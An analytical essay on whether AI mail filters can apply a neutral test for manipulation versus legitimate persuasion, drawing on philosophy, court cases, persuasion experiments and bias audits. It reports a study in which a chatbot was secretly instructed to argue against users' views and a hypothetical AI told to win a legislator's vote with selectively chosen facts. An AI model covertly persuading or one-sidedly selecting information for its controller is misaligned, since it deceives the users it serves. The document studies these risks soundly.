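# Can a neutral criterion separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion in AI filters?

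## What an AI filter against manipulation has to decide

An AI filter against manipulation is software that screens what reaches a person, such as letters, posts, search results and the output of other AI systems. It holds back or flags whatever would influence that person by illegitimate means, and it should let ordinary argument through. To tell the two apart, the software needs a criterion, which somebody has to choose.

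The principal is the person the AI acts for and whose beliefs the filter should protect. The setter is whoever decides the filter's criterion, which may be the developer, a government, an employer, the principal or the AI itself.

Filters differ in how severely they treat a message. Blocking removes it, and the principal may never learn that it existed. Ranking leaves it in the inbox but may place it so low that nobody opens it. A summary replaces the sender's words with the AI's. A label ("contains a disputed figure") or a warning leaves the original intact and adds a comment. Even these milder measures require the filter to decide first what counts as manipulation.

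Staff in the US Congress already use chatbots to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are now in use. House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot constituents' information, but most staffers told reporters that they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. The House's Copilot also refuses to write criticism of a party, a politician or a political group. That rule governs what the assistant writes, not which mail gets through, but it still holds staffers to a criterion that someone else set. Lobbyists and advocacy groups also use AI agents in their dealings with Congress, the newsletter Keeping Pace reported.

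### Persuasion, manipulation and the tests for them

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, proposed definitions that suit a filter fairly well, because they depend on how a message is likely to work and don't require knowing the sender's mind. In slightly simplified form, persuasion is influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. Manipulation is persuasion that exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Coercion is influence through an incentive that the target cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm.

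Legitimate persuasion is roughly what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion, meaning influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the evidence must withstand the target's scrutiny.

These definitions are serviceable, but someone still has to decide what counts as "relevant", "sound" and "trustworthy". Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the rival accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.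 A filter will have to process many messages like the coach's, with a sound argument and a manipulative one in the same paragraph.

Whoever sets the filter's test can use three kinds of criteria. A process criterion concerns how a message influences people, such as whether it bypasses reasoning or exploits a bias. A content criterion concerns what the message says, such as whether it is false or extreme. A harm criterion concerns what the message is likely to lead to. These criteria can give different results for the same message. El-Sayed and colleagues show how a sound process can lead to harm with the example of someone who decides, for good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. A rule may also combine criteria. The European Commission's proposed ban on manipulative AI, quoted in the same paper, required both a manipulative technique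 and significant harm.

Whichever test the setter picks, applying it may require a viewpoint judgement, meaning one that depends on which side of a disputed question is right or acceptable. If it does, the setter gains influence over the principal's opinions as well as their mail.

### Four messages before a vote

Suppose a legislator must vote next week on a bill to extend the operating licences of the country's nuclear plants. The legislator's small office receives thousands of messages, so an AI reads them first. This report uses four of those messages to test every criterion.

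- Message 1 comes from a retired engineer who supports the extension. The tone is calm and the reasoning orderly, but the letter contains a false statistic: it puts the plants' share of national electricity at twice the real figure.
- Message 2 comes from a parent who lives near one of the plants and opposes the extension. It describes what an evacuation of the town would involve. Everything in it is true, and it is frightening to read.
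- Message 3 supports the extension and contains only true facts. An industry group told an AI to win the legislator's vote, and the AI chose every fact for that side and left out the rest.
- Message 4 opposes the extension on moral grounds. Its author sincerely holds that no generation may leave waste to later ones, so that all plants must close, whatever the cost. Hardly anyone shares the view.

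Message 1 misinforms without any of the usual signs of manipulation, and its author may be mistaken. Message 2 shows such signs but doesn't misinform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists heightening a person's fear among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. It also lists inducing an emotion that makes a choice seem "more appropriate than it really is". Under that description, whether message 2 is manipulative depends on how dangerous the plants really are, which is part of what the legislator has to decide.

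No single sentence in message 3 is objectionable. According to the encyclopedia, selecting accurate information might itself be manipulative, and selection can certainly change beliefs, but every advocate selects information. Message 4 uses no trick and relies on no false fact. It differs from the others because its conclusion is far from what most people think. Two of the four messages favour the bill and two oppose it, and it is easy to imagine each method being used for the other side.

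### How strongly AI persuades

The case for a filter depends partly on how far messages can move people. Two large experiments from 2026 produced very different numbers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compares how well AI models and humans persuade people in text chats. The research was supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.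 Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims alone. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

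Those last findings matter more to a filter designer than the league table. They support the wish for outside help, because readers who cannot spot false claims are not giving the evidence the scrutiny that rational persuasion requires. Such readers would probably miss the engineer's false statistic in message 1. But the models persuaded mainly by supplying information, so a setter cannot treat persuasive strength as a sign of manipulation. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, likewise argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive by finding actions that really serve the other person's interests and presenting true evidence for them.

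It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a legislator's inbox, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat with a stranger, not people reading letters. The difference in effect between a chat and a letter may be modest, though. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier British study of more than 42,000 people in which conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single static message, depending on the model. The static message would then have roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

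Opinions are also an imperfect guide to votes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, yet the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion over the long run, but it does little to reduce the concern when a legislator is due to vote next week.

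Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let registered voters in three US states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

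Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month. In the stealth group, 40 per cent of people never encountered the argument. Users rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

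Timing may explain part of the tenfold gap between the overt and stealth effects. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, but many of the stealth arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey, and the British follow-up shows how much an effect can fade. Timing does not seem to explain the whole gap, because even among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the stealth effect was 0.099, less than a third of the overt one.

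One reading of this result is that nobody needs a filter, because too few people listen for persuasion to work. Tadepalli (2026) argues this in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, using the 2026 US midterm elections, where one campaign's chatbots got an answer from only 1.7 per cent of the voters they texted. The argument is strong for the general public but weaker for legislators, because their offices have a duty to open their mail and one legislator's vote is worth far more effort to a lobbyist than one citizen's.

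The experiment bears more directly on the setter. The user's own assistant covertly tried to persuade the user, on instructions from whoever controlled it, and a filter's setter would have the same kind of control. A setter who slips a sentence or two into an assistant's replies apparently gains little and risks discovery. But Velez and colleagues did not test an assistant that blocks, ranks or selects messages, and they note that interventions that draw on biased sources could have larger effects. They also observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can find it. If a filter blocks a letter, the legislator sees no sign of it, and an auditor would need the filter's records to find it.

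### The dilemma

A principal without a filter is exposed to manipulation by anyone who writes, but a filter exposes the principal to manipulation by its setter. A legislator who reads unscreened mail faces senders who can hire, for very little, an advocate that out-argues champion debaters and makes more claims than anyone in the office has time to check. The industry group behind message 3 controls only one letter, while the setter controls which letters the legislator sees. A government acting as setter could decide what legislators hear about its own bill. Making the legislator the setter does not fully solve the problem, because whoever writes the criterion may already have been manipulated. Some people therefore look to what the principal would conclude after long reflection, an idea that the AI alignment researchers Wei Dai and Paul Christiano have debated. It would matter far less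 who the setter was if a setter could state and apply the criterion without taking a side on nuclear power.

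## How to say what "neutral" means and test for it

A setter who promises a neutral filter may mean any of four things. The reasons for the rule may be neutral, so that nobody chose it because of their views on nuclear power. The wording may be neutral, so that it names no viewpoint. The application may be neutral, so that supporters and opponents of the bill who write in the same way get the same treatment. Or the effect may be neutral, so that supporters and opponents lose equal shares of their messages. Two people can agree on everything a filter did and still disagree about whether it was neutral, because they mean different things by the word.

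### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers face a version of this problem, because many liberals hold that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes two ways to judge a state's neutrality by its intentions. Neutrality of aim forbids policies meant to make one way of life more or less successful. Neutrality of justification forbids policies whose fundamental reason is a judgement about a way of life's value.

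Patten objects that both let too much through. Legislators might give one church official privileges because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, without any opinion on whether its teaching is true. The policy plainly isn't neutral, even though their reason for it is. A government could do the same with a filter that holds back only the angry letters against the nuclear bill, to spare the staff. Reasons are also hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that officials' aims are not always visible and that they may have several at once.

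Judging neutrality by effects has the opposite fault, since hardly any policy passes. Patten observes that even the basic liberties disadvantage unpopular ways of living, compared with a regime that prevented people from leaving them. According to the encyclopedia's notes to the same entry, most defenders of neutrality mention neutral effects only to set the idea aside, though the philosopher Steven Wall thinks they do so too quickly.

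Patten prefers to ask whether a policy accommodates rival views equally. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. The many softball players get their games, while the few cricketers never find enough people for a match, but the town has treated both groups alike. For a filter, equal accommodation would mean considering every letter on the same terms, whatever happens to the cause it supports. This is close to what a neutral rule requires, which is that whoever sets the rule can both state and apply it without judging viewpoints.

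Patten accepts that the wish to be neutral is itself a value that not everybody shares, but denies that this matters much. A country can be neutral between Denmark and Norway even if its reason, keeping Sweden's friendship, is not neutral. Similarly, a setter can adopt a neutral rule out of respect for the legislator's independence, without needing an opinion on reactors. However, Patten gives no neutral treatment to outlooks that are hostile to other people's self-determination, so somebody has to decide which outlooks those are.

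### Content and viewpoint in US law

US courts distinguish content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its subject or message, from viewpoint-based laws, which restrict one opinion on a subject and allow the opposite one. Colorado had banned conversion therapy, which tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found that the ban discriminated by viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talks with clients. It let her help a teenager accept a same-sex orientation but barred her from trying to change it.

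Trademark law provides an example of a rule that is content-based without being viewpoint-based. The trademark office refuses to register a mark that identifies a living person who has not consented in writing. An examiner must read the mark to apply the rule, so it depends on content. But it applies to praise and mockery alike, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in Vidal v. Elster (2024) that it does not single out marks by ideology or opinion. (The effect may still be lopsided, since politicians presumably consent more readily to praise.)

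Justice Kagan's concurring opinion in *Chiles* contains a test that also works for filters. She imagined a law that mirrored Colorado's by banning therapy that affirms a minor's orientation, and concluded that the Constitution would treat both laws the same way. The mirror image of the rule "flag letters that exaggerate the dangers of nuclear power" is "flag letters that play down the dangers of nuclear power". The two rules would catch different people, so the original is viewpoint-based. The rule "flag letters whose figures contradict the official statistics" stays the same when the sides are swapped. It is content-based but doesn't depend on which side a letter takes, so it would catch the engineer's false statistic in message 1 whichever way the engineer argued.

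Wording that names no side can still favour one. Kagan wrote in an earlier case that a restriction on a whole subject may have the intent or effect of helping some ideas over others (reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *Justice Kagan's Arguments for "Relax[ing] Our Guard"*, 2026). A filter that held back every letter about reactor accidents would mention neither supporters nor opponents, but it would silence mostly opponents. US courts therefore presume content-based laws invalid in most contexts, as they do viewpoint-based laws, although the Supreme Court calls viewpoint discrimination the more egregious (*Content Under Pressure*, 2022). These doctrines restrain governments. If the setter is a private developer or a legislator's own office, it can borrow the distinction but usually has no legal duty to respect it.

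### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no AI system can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. They reason that any response to a political topic takes some position, since even the midpoint between left and right is a moderate position, and inaction helps whichever side is stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself affirms tolerance and civility. No one could confirm that a system was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. People with opinions also produce and select the training data, and a model whose answers vary at random may lean one way in a given case even if it is neutral on average.

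These arguments apply more strongly to some filters than others. The point about moderates counts against a filter that favours middle-of-the-road letters, but hardly against one that looks for false urgency. The stronger side's advantage is an unequal effect, and hidden intentions make neutral reasons hard to verify. Patten's answer deals with the complaint that neutrality rests on values, and Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts its basis in values such as tolerance. The technical argument seems to deserve the most weight against a rule that names no side, because a biased model can apply such a rule unevenly. Auditors can try to measure how unevenly the model applies it.

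Fisher and colleagues also think neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, an AI can refuse, give a related but non-committal reply, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's leanings, or come with a published account of its biases. Across the market, people can choose among many systems with different leanings.

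Several of these would serve the legislator badly. A filter that refused to judge political letters would be fair but useless. One that mirrored the legislator's leanings might hide the letters most likely to change the legislator's mind. Showing "all reasonable views" requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable, and that person could easily exclude the absolutist in message 4. Publishing the filter's leanings is more attractive, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can still sway people who know it is biased. They also warn that the quality of information may differ by political viewpoint, in which case equal treatment could let in more bad information from one side.

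### The swap test

Even-handed application is the easiest of the four meanings to test. A swap test checks whether a filter treats two messages alike when they use the same method to argue for opposite conclusions. An auditor could run one on the legislator's filter as follows.

1. Take a message that the filter has judged and describe its method without its conclusion. Message 2 gives a vivid, true account of what a rare disaster would involve, and no probabilities.
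2. Write a twin that uses this method for the other side. A parent who supports the extension might describe what a winter blackout would do to the hospital ward that keeps their child alive.
3. Match the length, tone, accuracy and apparent sender. Ask a supporter and an opponent of the bill to confirm that the twins really match.
4. Give the filter each twin in a separate session, several times over, because a language model may judge the same text differently on different occasions. Record whether it blocks, demotes, summarises or labels the letter.
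5. Repeat this with many pairs, and count those in which the filter penalises only one twin, and on which side.

The direction of the differences matters as much as their number. If the filter treated 20 pairs out of 100 unequally, and chance alone decided which twin was treated worse, a split of 17 to 3 or more uneven would occur in only about one in 400 such tests.

A filter can pass the swap test by blocking everything or nothing. A more serious problem is that two messages with opposite conclusions rarely have equally good evidence behind them. If a blackout is a hundred times as likely as an evacuation, the two parents' letters are equally frightening, but one is more misleading. If manipulation means making a choice seem more appropriate than it is, one letter might be manipulative and the other not. It would then be a mistake to treat them identically, but the auditor can't conclude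 that without making a judgement about nuclear risk.

The justices in *Chiles* divided over much the same issue. Justice Jackson, dissenting, argued that Colorado had good grounds for treating the two kinds of therapy differently because of a broad medical consensus that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. The majority replied that the American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and that under Jackson's reasoning a law of that era could have stopped counsellors from affirming gay clients. The setter of a filter faces the same trade-off. Equal treatment will sometimes mean treating a sound letter like an unsound one, while unequal treatment based on current evidence will sometimes suppress a view that later turns out to be right. A failed swap test is therefore a reason to look at the pair again, and only a consistent pattern that the evidence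 cannot explain should count as bias.

### What AI developers have measured

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is the nearest thing to a large-scale swap test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it during what Fortune (2025) described as a Trump administration campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair asked for help from opposing political perspectives, for example with a persuasive essay or a funny story. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

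Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. It also measured refusal rates, which ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4. The grader was one of the models tested, which could have biased the scores, but it did not give itself the highest score, and other graders produced broadly similar results.

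For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

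This scoring also depends on judgements about viewpoints. OpenAI penalises unequal coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so somebody must first decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

A more serious problem for a setter is that both companies tested what an assistant writes, not what it lets through. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select the sources, but selecting sources is the part of an assistant's work that most resembles filtering. A model could write equally good essays for both sides of the nuclear debate and still flag one side's letters more often.

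*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the filter's task. It gave models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and changed the countries involved. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent. Removing the pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially lowered both Qwen models' bias scores. Much of their unequal treatment was therefore in whether they engaged with a scenario at all, which is the kind of decision a filter makes about every letter.

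Results for one language may not hold for another. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading scheme to requests in different languages and found that models' political neutrality varied with the language. An office that receives mail in two languages would have to run the swap test in both.

Another option is to ask users. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users' perceptions are a reasonable guide to whether people will trust a chatbot, but they are little use for testing a filter that blocks a legislator's mail, because the legislator never sees the blocked letters.

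### Auditing a filter on real mail

An audit can go further than a swap test by using the letters that actually arrive. Suppose supporters and opponents of the bill each send 500 letters, and the auditors judge 50 on each side to be manipulative. The filter catches 80 per cent of the manipulative letters on both sides, but it wrongly flags 4 per cent of the supporters' legitimate letters and 12 per cent of the opponents'. A legitimate letter from an opponent is therefore three times as likely to be flagged as one from a supporter, and fewer than half of the flags on opponents' letters are correct (see the first two rows of the table).

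| | Manipulative letters (of 500) | Caught | Wrongly flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors, supporters | 50 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 69% |
| Unequal errors, opponents | 50 | 40 | 54 | 94 | 43% |
| Equal errors, supporters | 100 | 80 | 16 | 96 | 83% |
| Equal errors, opponents | 50 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 69% |

Now suppose that the setter repairs the filter so that it catches 80 per cent of manipulative letters and wrongly flags 4 per cent of legitimate ones from each side. In the next batch of mail, supporters send 100 manipulative letters and opponents still send 50. The filter flags 96 letters from supporters and 58 from opponents, so it affects the two sides unequally even though its error rates are the same for both.

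The setter could make the totals match only by making the filter worse. To reach 96 flags on the opponents' side without catching more manipulation, the filter would have to flag 56 of their 450 legitimate letters, an error rate of just over 12 per cent, which is about as bad as before the repair. Alternatively, it could catch only 42 of the supporters' 100 manipulative letters instead of 80. Unless both sides manipulate equally often, a setter has to choose between equal error rates and equal losses.

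Totals alone would also mislead an outside critic. A biased filter produced a split of 94 to 58 and an even-handed one produced 96 to 58, so nobody could tell which filter was biased without knowing which letters were manipulative.

The dispute is about that knowledge. The biased filter wrongly flagged 54 opponents' letters. Suppose 36 of them resemble message 2, true but frightening, and a second team of auditors counts such letters as manipulative. By that team's labels, opponents sent 86 manipulative letters, and the filter caught 76 of them. It wrongly flagged only 18 of the other 414, or about 4 per cent. Most of the apparent bias against opponents has gone, although the filter has not changed.

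Disagreement of this kind is likely. When Anthropic had people grade pairs of responses in a similar exercise, they agreed 85 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 per cent of the time on even-handedness, but models can agree because they make the same mistake. The two models also applied the term differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

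Auditors could have supporters and opponents of the bill label the letters separately, and keep only the letters that both groups label the same way. This would make the audit harder to dispute, but it would also drop letters like message 2, where the legislator most needs to know how the filter behaves.

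## How to choose a criterion based on the method of influence

A rule about methods seems like the natural way to keep a filter neutral, because a setter who looks only at how a letter influences its reader should be able to apply the rule without an opinion on nuclear power. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a method manipulative. A setter needs to know how much manipulation each account identifies, and whether anyone could apply it to a letter without first deciding who is right about nuclear power.

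### Bypassing reason

Ordinary argument works through a person's reasoning, so one might define manipulation as influence that bypasses it. Taken strictly, this definition covers only influence that changes behaviour without any deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal "Drink Coke" message, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Hypnosis and conditioning would also qualify. A setter could apply this rule without judging viewpoints, but the filter would catch almost nothing. The target of a guilt trip, exaggeration or peer pressure still deliberates, so none of these would count, and all four letters to the legislator would pass.

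Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version, which the encyclopedia quotes. They define manipulation as "hidden influence", which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers deception, misdirection and framing effects. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. But the definition misses nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but that still excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone and openly wants the phone.

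These counterexamples matter less to someone choosing a filter's criterion than to a philosopher, because a filter can look for particular kinds of concealment. Whether a letter signed by "local families" comes from an industry group is a question of fact that doesn't depend on whether the group is right. A rule against concealed sponsors would therefore stay the same if supporters and opponents changed places. Hidden influence in general is harder to judge because it depends on what the reader can notice. For example, a newly elected legislator may not know, as an experienced one does, that lobbyists leave things out.

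Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If every non-rational influence perverts a decision, then guilt trips and nagging count as manipulation, but so do many things that few people would call manipulative. The encyclopedia's examples include dressing up for a job interview, showing graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, even when they tell the smoker nothing new, and appealing to the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions. A filter with this rule would flag the parent's letter (message 2) however dangerous the plants were. It would not need to judge viewpoints, but it would probably flag one side more often, since an evacuation is easier to make vivid than a higher electricity bill.

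The obvious repair is to count fitting emotions as part of good reasoning. Fear of a real danger helps people respond to it, so health warnings and appeals to the Golden Rule become acceptable again. But whoever sets the rule must now decide which emotions fit, and according to the encyclopedia's entry, as revised in March 2026, this is close to the question that "bypassing reason" was supposed to answer. The strict rule misses most manipulation, the loose rule flags much innocent persuasion, and the repaired rule requires the setter to judge disputed matters such as how safe reactors are.

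### Failing to track reasons

Other philosophers think manipulation is bad for reasoning but don't claim that it avoids reasoning. The encyclopedia quotes three of them. Jason Hanna describes manipulation as intentional, non-rational influence that makes the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their own reasons, so that the victims do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. By these definitions, a graphic health warning is not manipulative if it makes smokers take a real risk as seriously as they should.

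Such accounts are partly motivated by cases in which the victim reasons perfectly well. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. The candidate relies on the voters' ability to draw conclusions from what they hear. In a more extreme case, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. James presents the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques, after calm reflection, kills himself. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons or sound arguments.

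One could reply that James does some other wrong and isn't a manipulator. Either way, the fault lies in his motive, since the same arguments would be unobjectionable in a philosophy book. A filter that processes only the text cannot distinguish his arguments from the book's. Even if a filter could detect his motive, it could protect Jacques only by withholding the arguments. Few legislators would want a filter to withhold a lobbyist's sound arguments, because these are useful whatever the lobbyist's motive.

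The encyclopedia raises a different difficulty, which is that "reasons" can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential. A legislator's reasons come from the merits of the bill, the wishes of constituents and the next election. A letter warning the legislator that voting for the bill will mean losing the next election may improve their grasp of prudential reasons while distracting them from moral ones. To say whether the letter makes deliberation worse, the setter has to decide which reasons ought to count in the vote, and that decision will often settle much of the argument about how to vote.

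### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, tried to be more specific about what goes wrong. He pictures a manipulator operating three levers in another person's mind, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. In his view, a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from these ideals. In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only regret is appropriate.

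On this account, both lies and distracting true statements count as manipulation. Noggle includes red herrings and floods of irrelevant information that keep someone from concentrating on what matters. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, gives a political example of such a flood. A member of Congress speaks at length about obscure programmes and their acronyms, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Her listeners are so confused that they are grateful for any interpretation. AI senders could easily overwhelm readers in the same way, since their advantage over human debaters seems to come from writing more.

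The account also explains why an emotional appeal can be innocent. In a passage that Barnhill quotes, Noggle considers someone who vividly describes starving children so that the listener gives their suffering its proper moral weight. He calls this non-rational counselling, not manipulation. The writer of message 2 could say the same about the evacuation.

Nagging, charm and emotional blackmail are the standard counterexamples, because they don't seem to trick anybody. Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is also too broad. In one of her invented cases, the adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected. This makes Bush more self-interested than he ought to be, yet it seems like ordinary political advice. Barnhill therefore counts influence as manipulation only if it makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically go against their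 interests, or are likely to in the case at hand. She also excludes lying and intimidation, and admits that these exclusions may look ad hoc.

A filter built on her amended definition might protect the legislator's career better than their judgement. It would allow an honest warning that the legislator will lose their seat if they vote for the bill, even if the warning stopped them from thinking about energy policy at all.

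A setter who adopts any version of the trickery account will need a standard for "relevant" and "appropriate". Noggle concedes that there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant and no established test of which emotion a situation calls for. He notes that reasonable people disagree about whether something merits anger or only annoyance.

### Pressure

In all the cases that trickery leaves out, the manipulator makes it unpleasant to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to keep the doctor happy. The pressure is stronger than in persuasion but weaker than in coercion, and the three writers call such in-between cases manipulation.

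Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so its failure to cover deception is not a strong objection. But they still lack an explanation of what pressure and trickery have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposed that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this will convince people. The doctor's patient may not have made a mistake if staying on good terms with the doctor is worth taking a pill.

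Pressure is also a normal part of politics. Constituents are entitled to say "Vote for this bill and I will never vote for you again", which pressures a legislator without coercing them. A setter would have to list the acceptable kinds of pressure, perhaps allowing threats to withdraw a vote and excluding threats to picket a child's school. Such a list depends on values, but not on a view about nuclear power, since either side could make either threat. Process criteria can therefore be evaluative without requiring a viewpoint judgement. The list would not help the legislator with the four letters, because none of them exerts this kind of pressure.

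### Carelessness about reasons

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) faults manipulators for choosing whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the other person reasons. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk that is indifferent to truth, whereas a lie is meant to mislead. *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds that manipulators violate norms of belief or emotion only as a side effect.

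This criterion covers both the trickster and the nag, and it doesn't require malice. It also allows for manipulation that leads to a true belief. In Shakespeare's play, Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Klenk points out that even if she had been, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it.

The account is especially useful for automated senders. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever best produce a desired behaviour, such as a vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm may end up using tricks that nobody intended. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation in the full sense, but Klenk's account counts it as manipulation to the extent that the system operates without regard to how it influences people. Message 3 fits the account well because the industry group told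 its AI to win a vote, not to inform a legislator.

Carelessness has two drawbacks as a filter's criterion. It would cover much of the professional advocacy on both sides, including letters that happen to be informative, since a good reason is sometimes the most effective means of persuasion. It also depends on why the sender chose these words, and the letter doesn't contain that information. When an AI writes the letter, the instructions it received may partly explain the choice. An office that could demand those instructions could apply Klenk's test without an opinion on reactors, but ordinary correspondents don't enclose them.

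### How a view of the issue gets back in

Guilt is the clearest example of why a method is hard to judge apart from its subject. Barnhill compares two cases in which a father, Mike, spends a weekend making his daughter, Janice, feel guilty until she does what he wants. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Mike really thinks she should save her money, but he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it, and she does. Barnhill calls only the first case manipulation, because Mike thinks the guilt is excessive only in that case.

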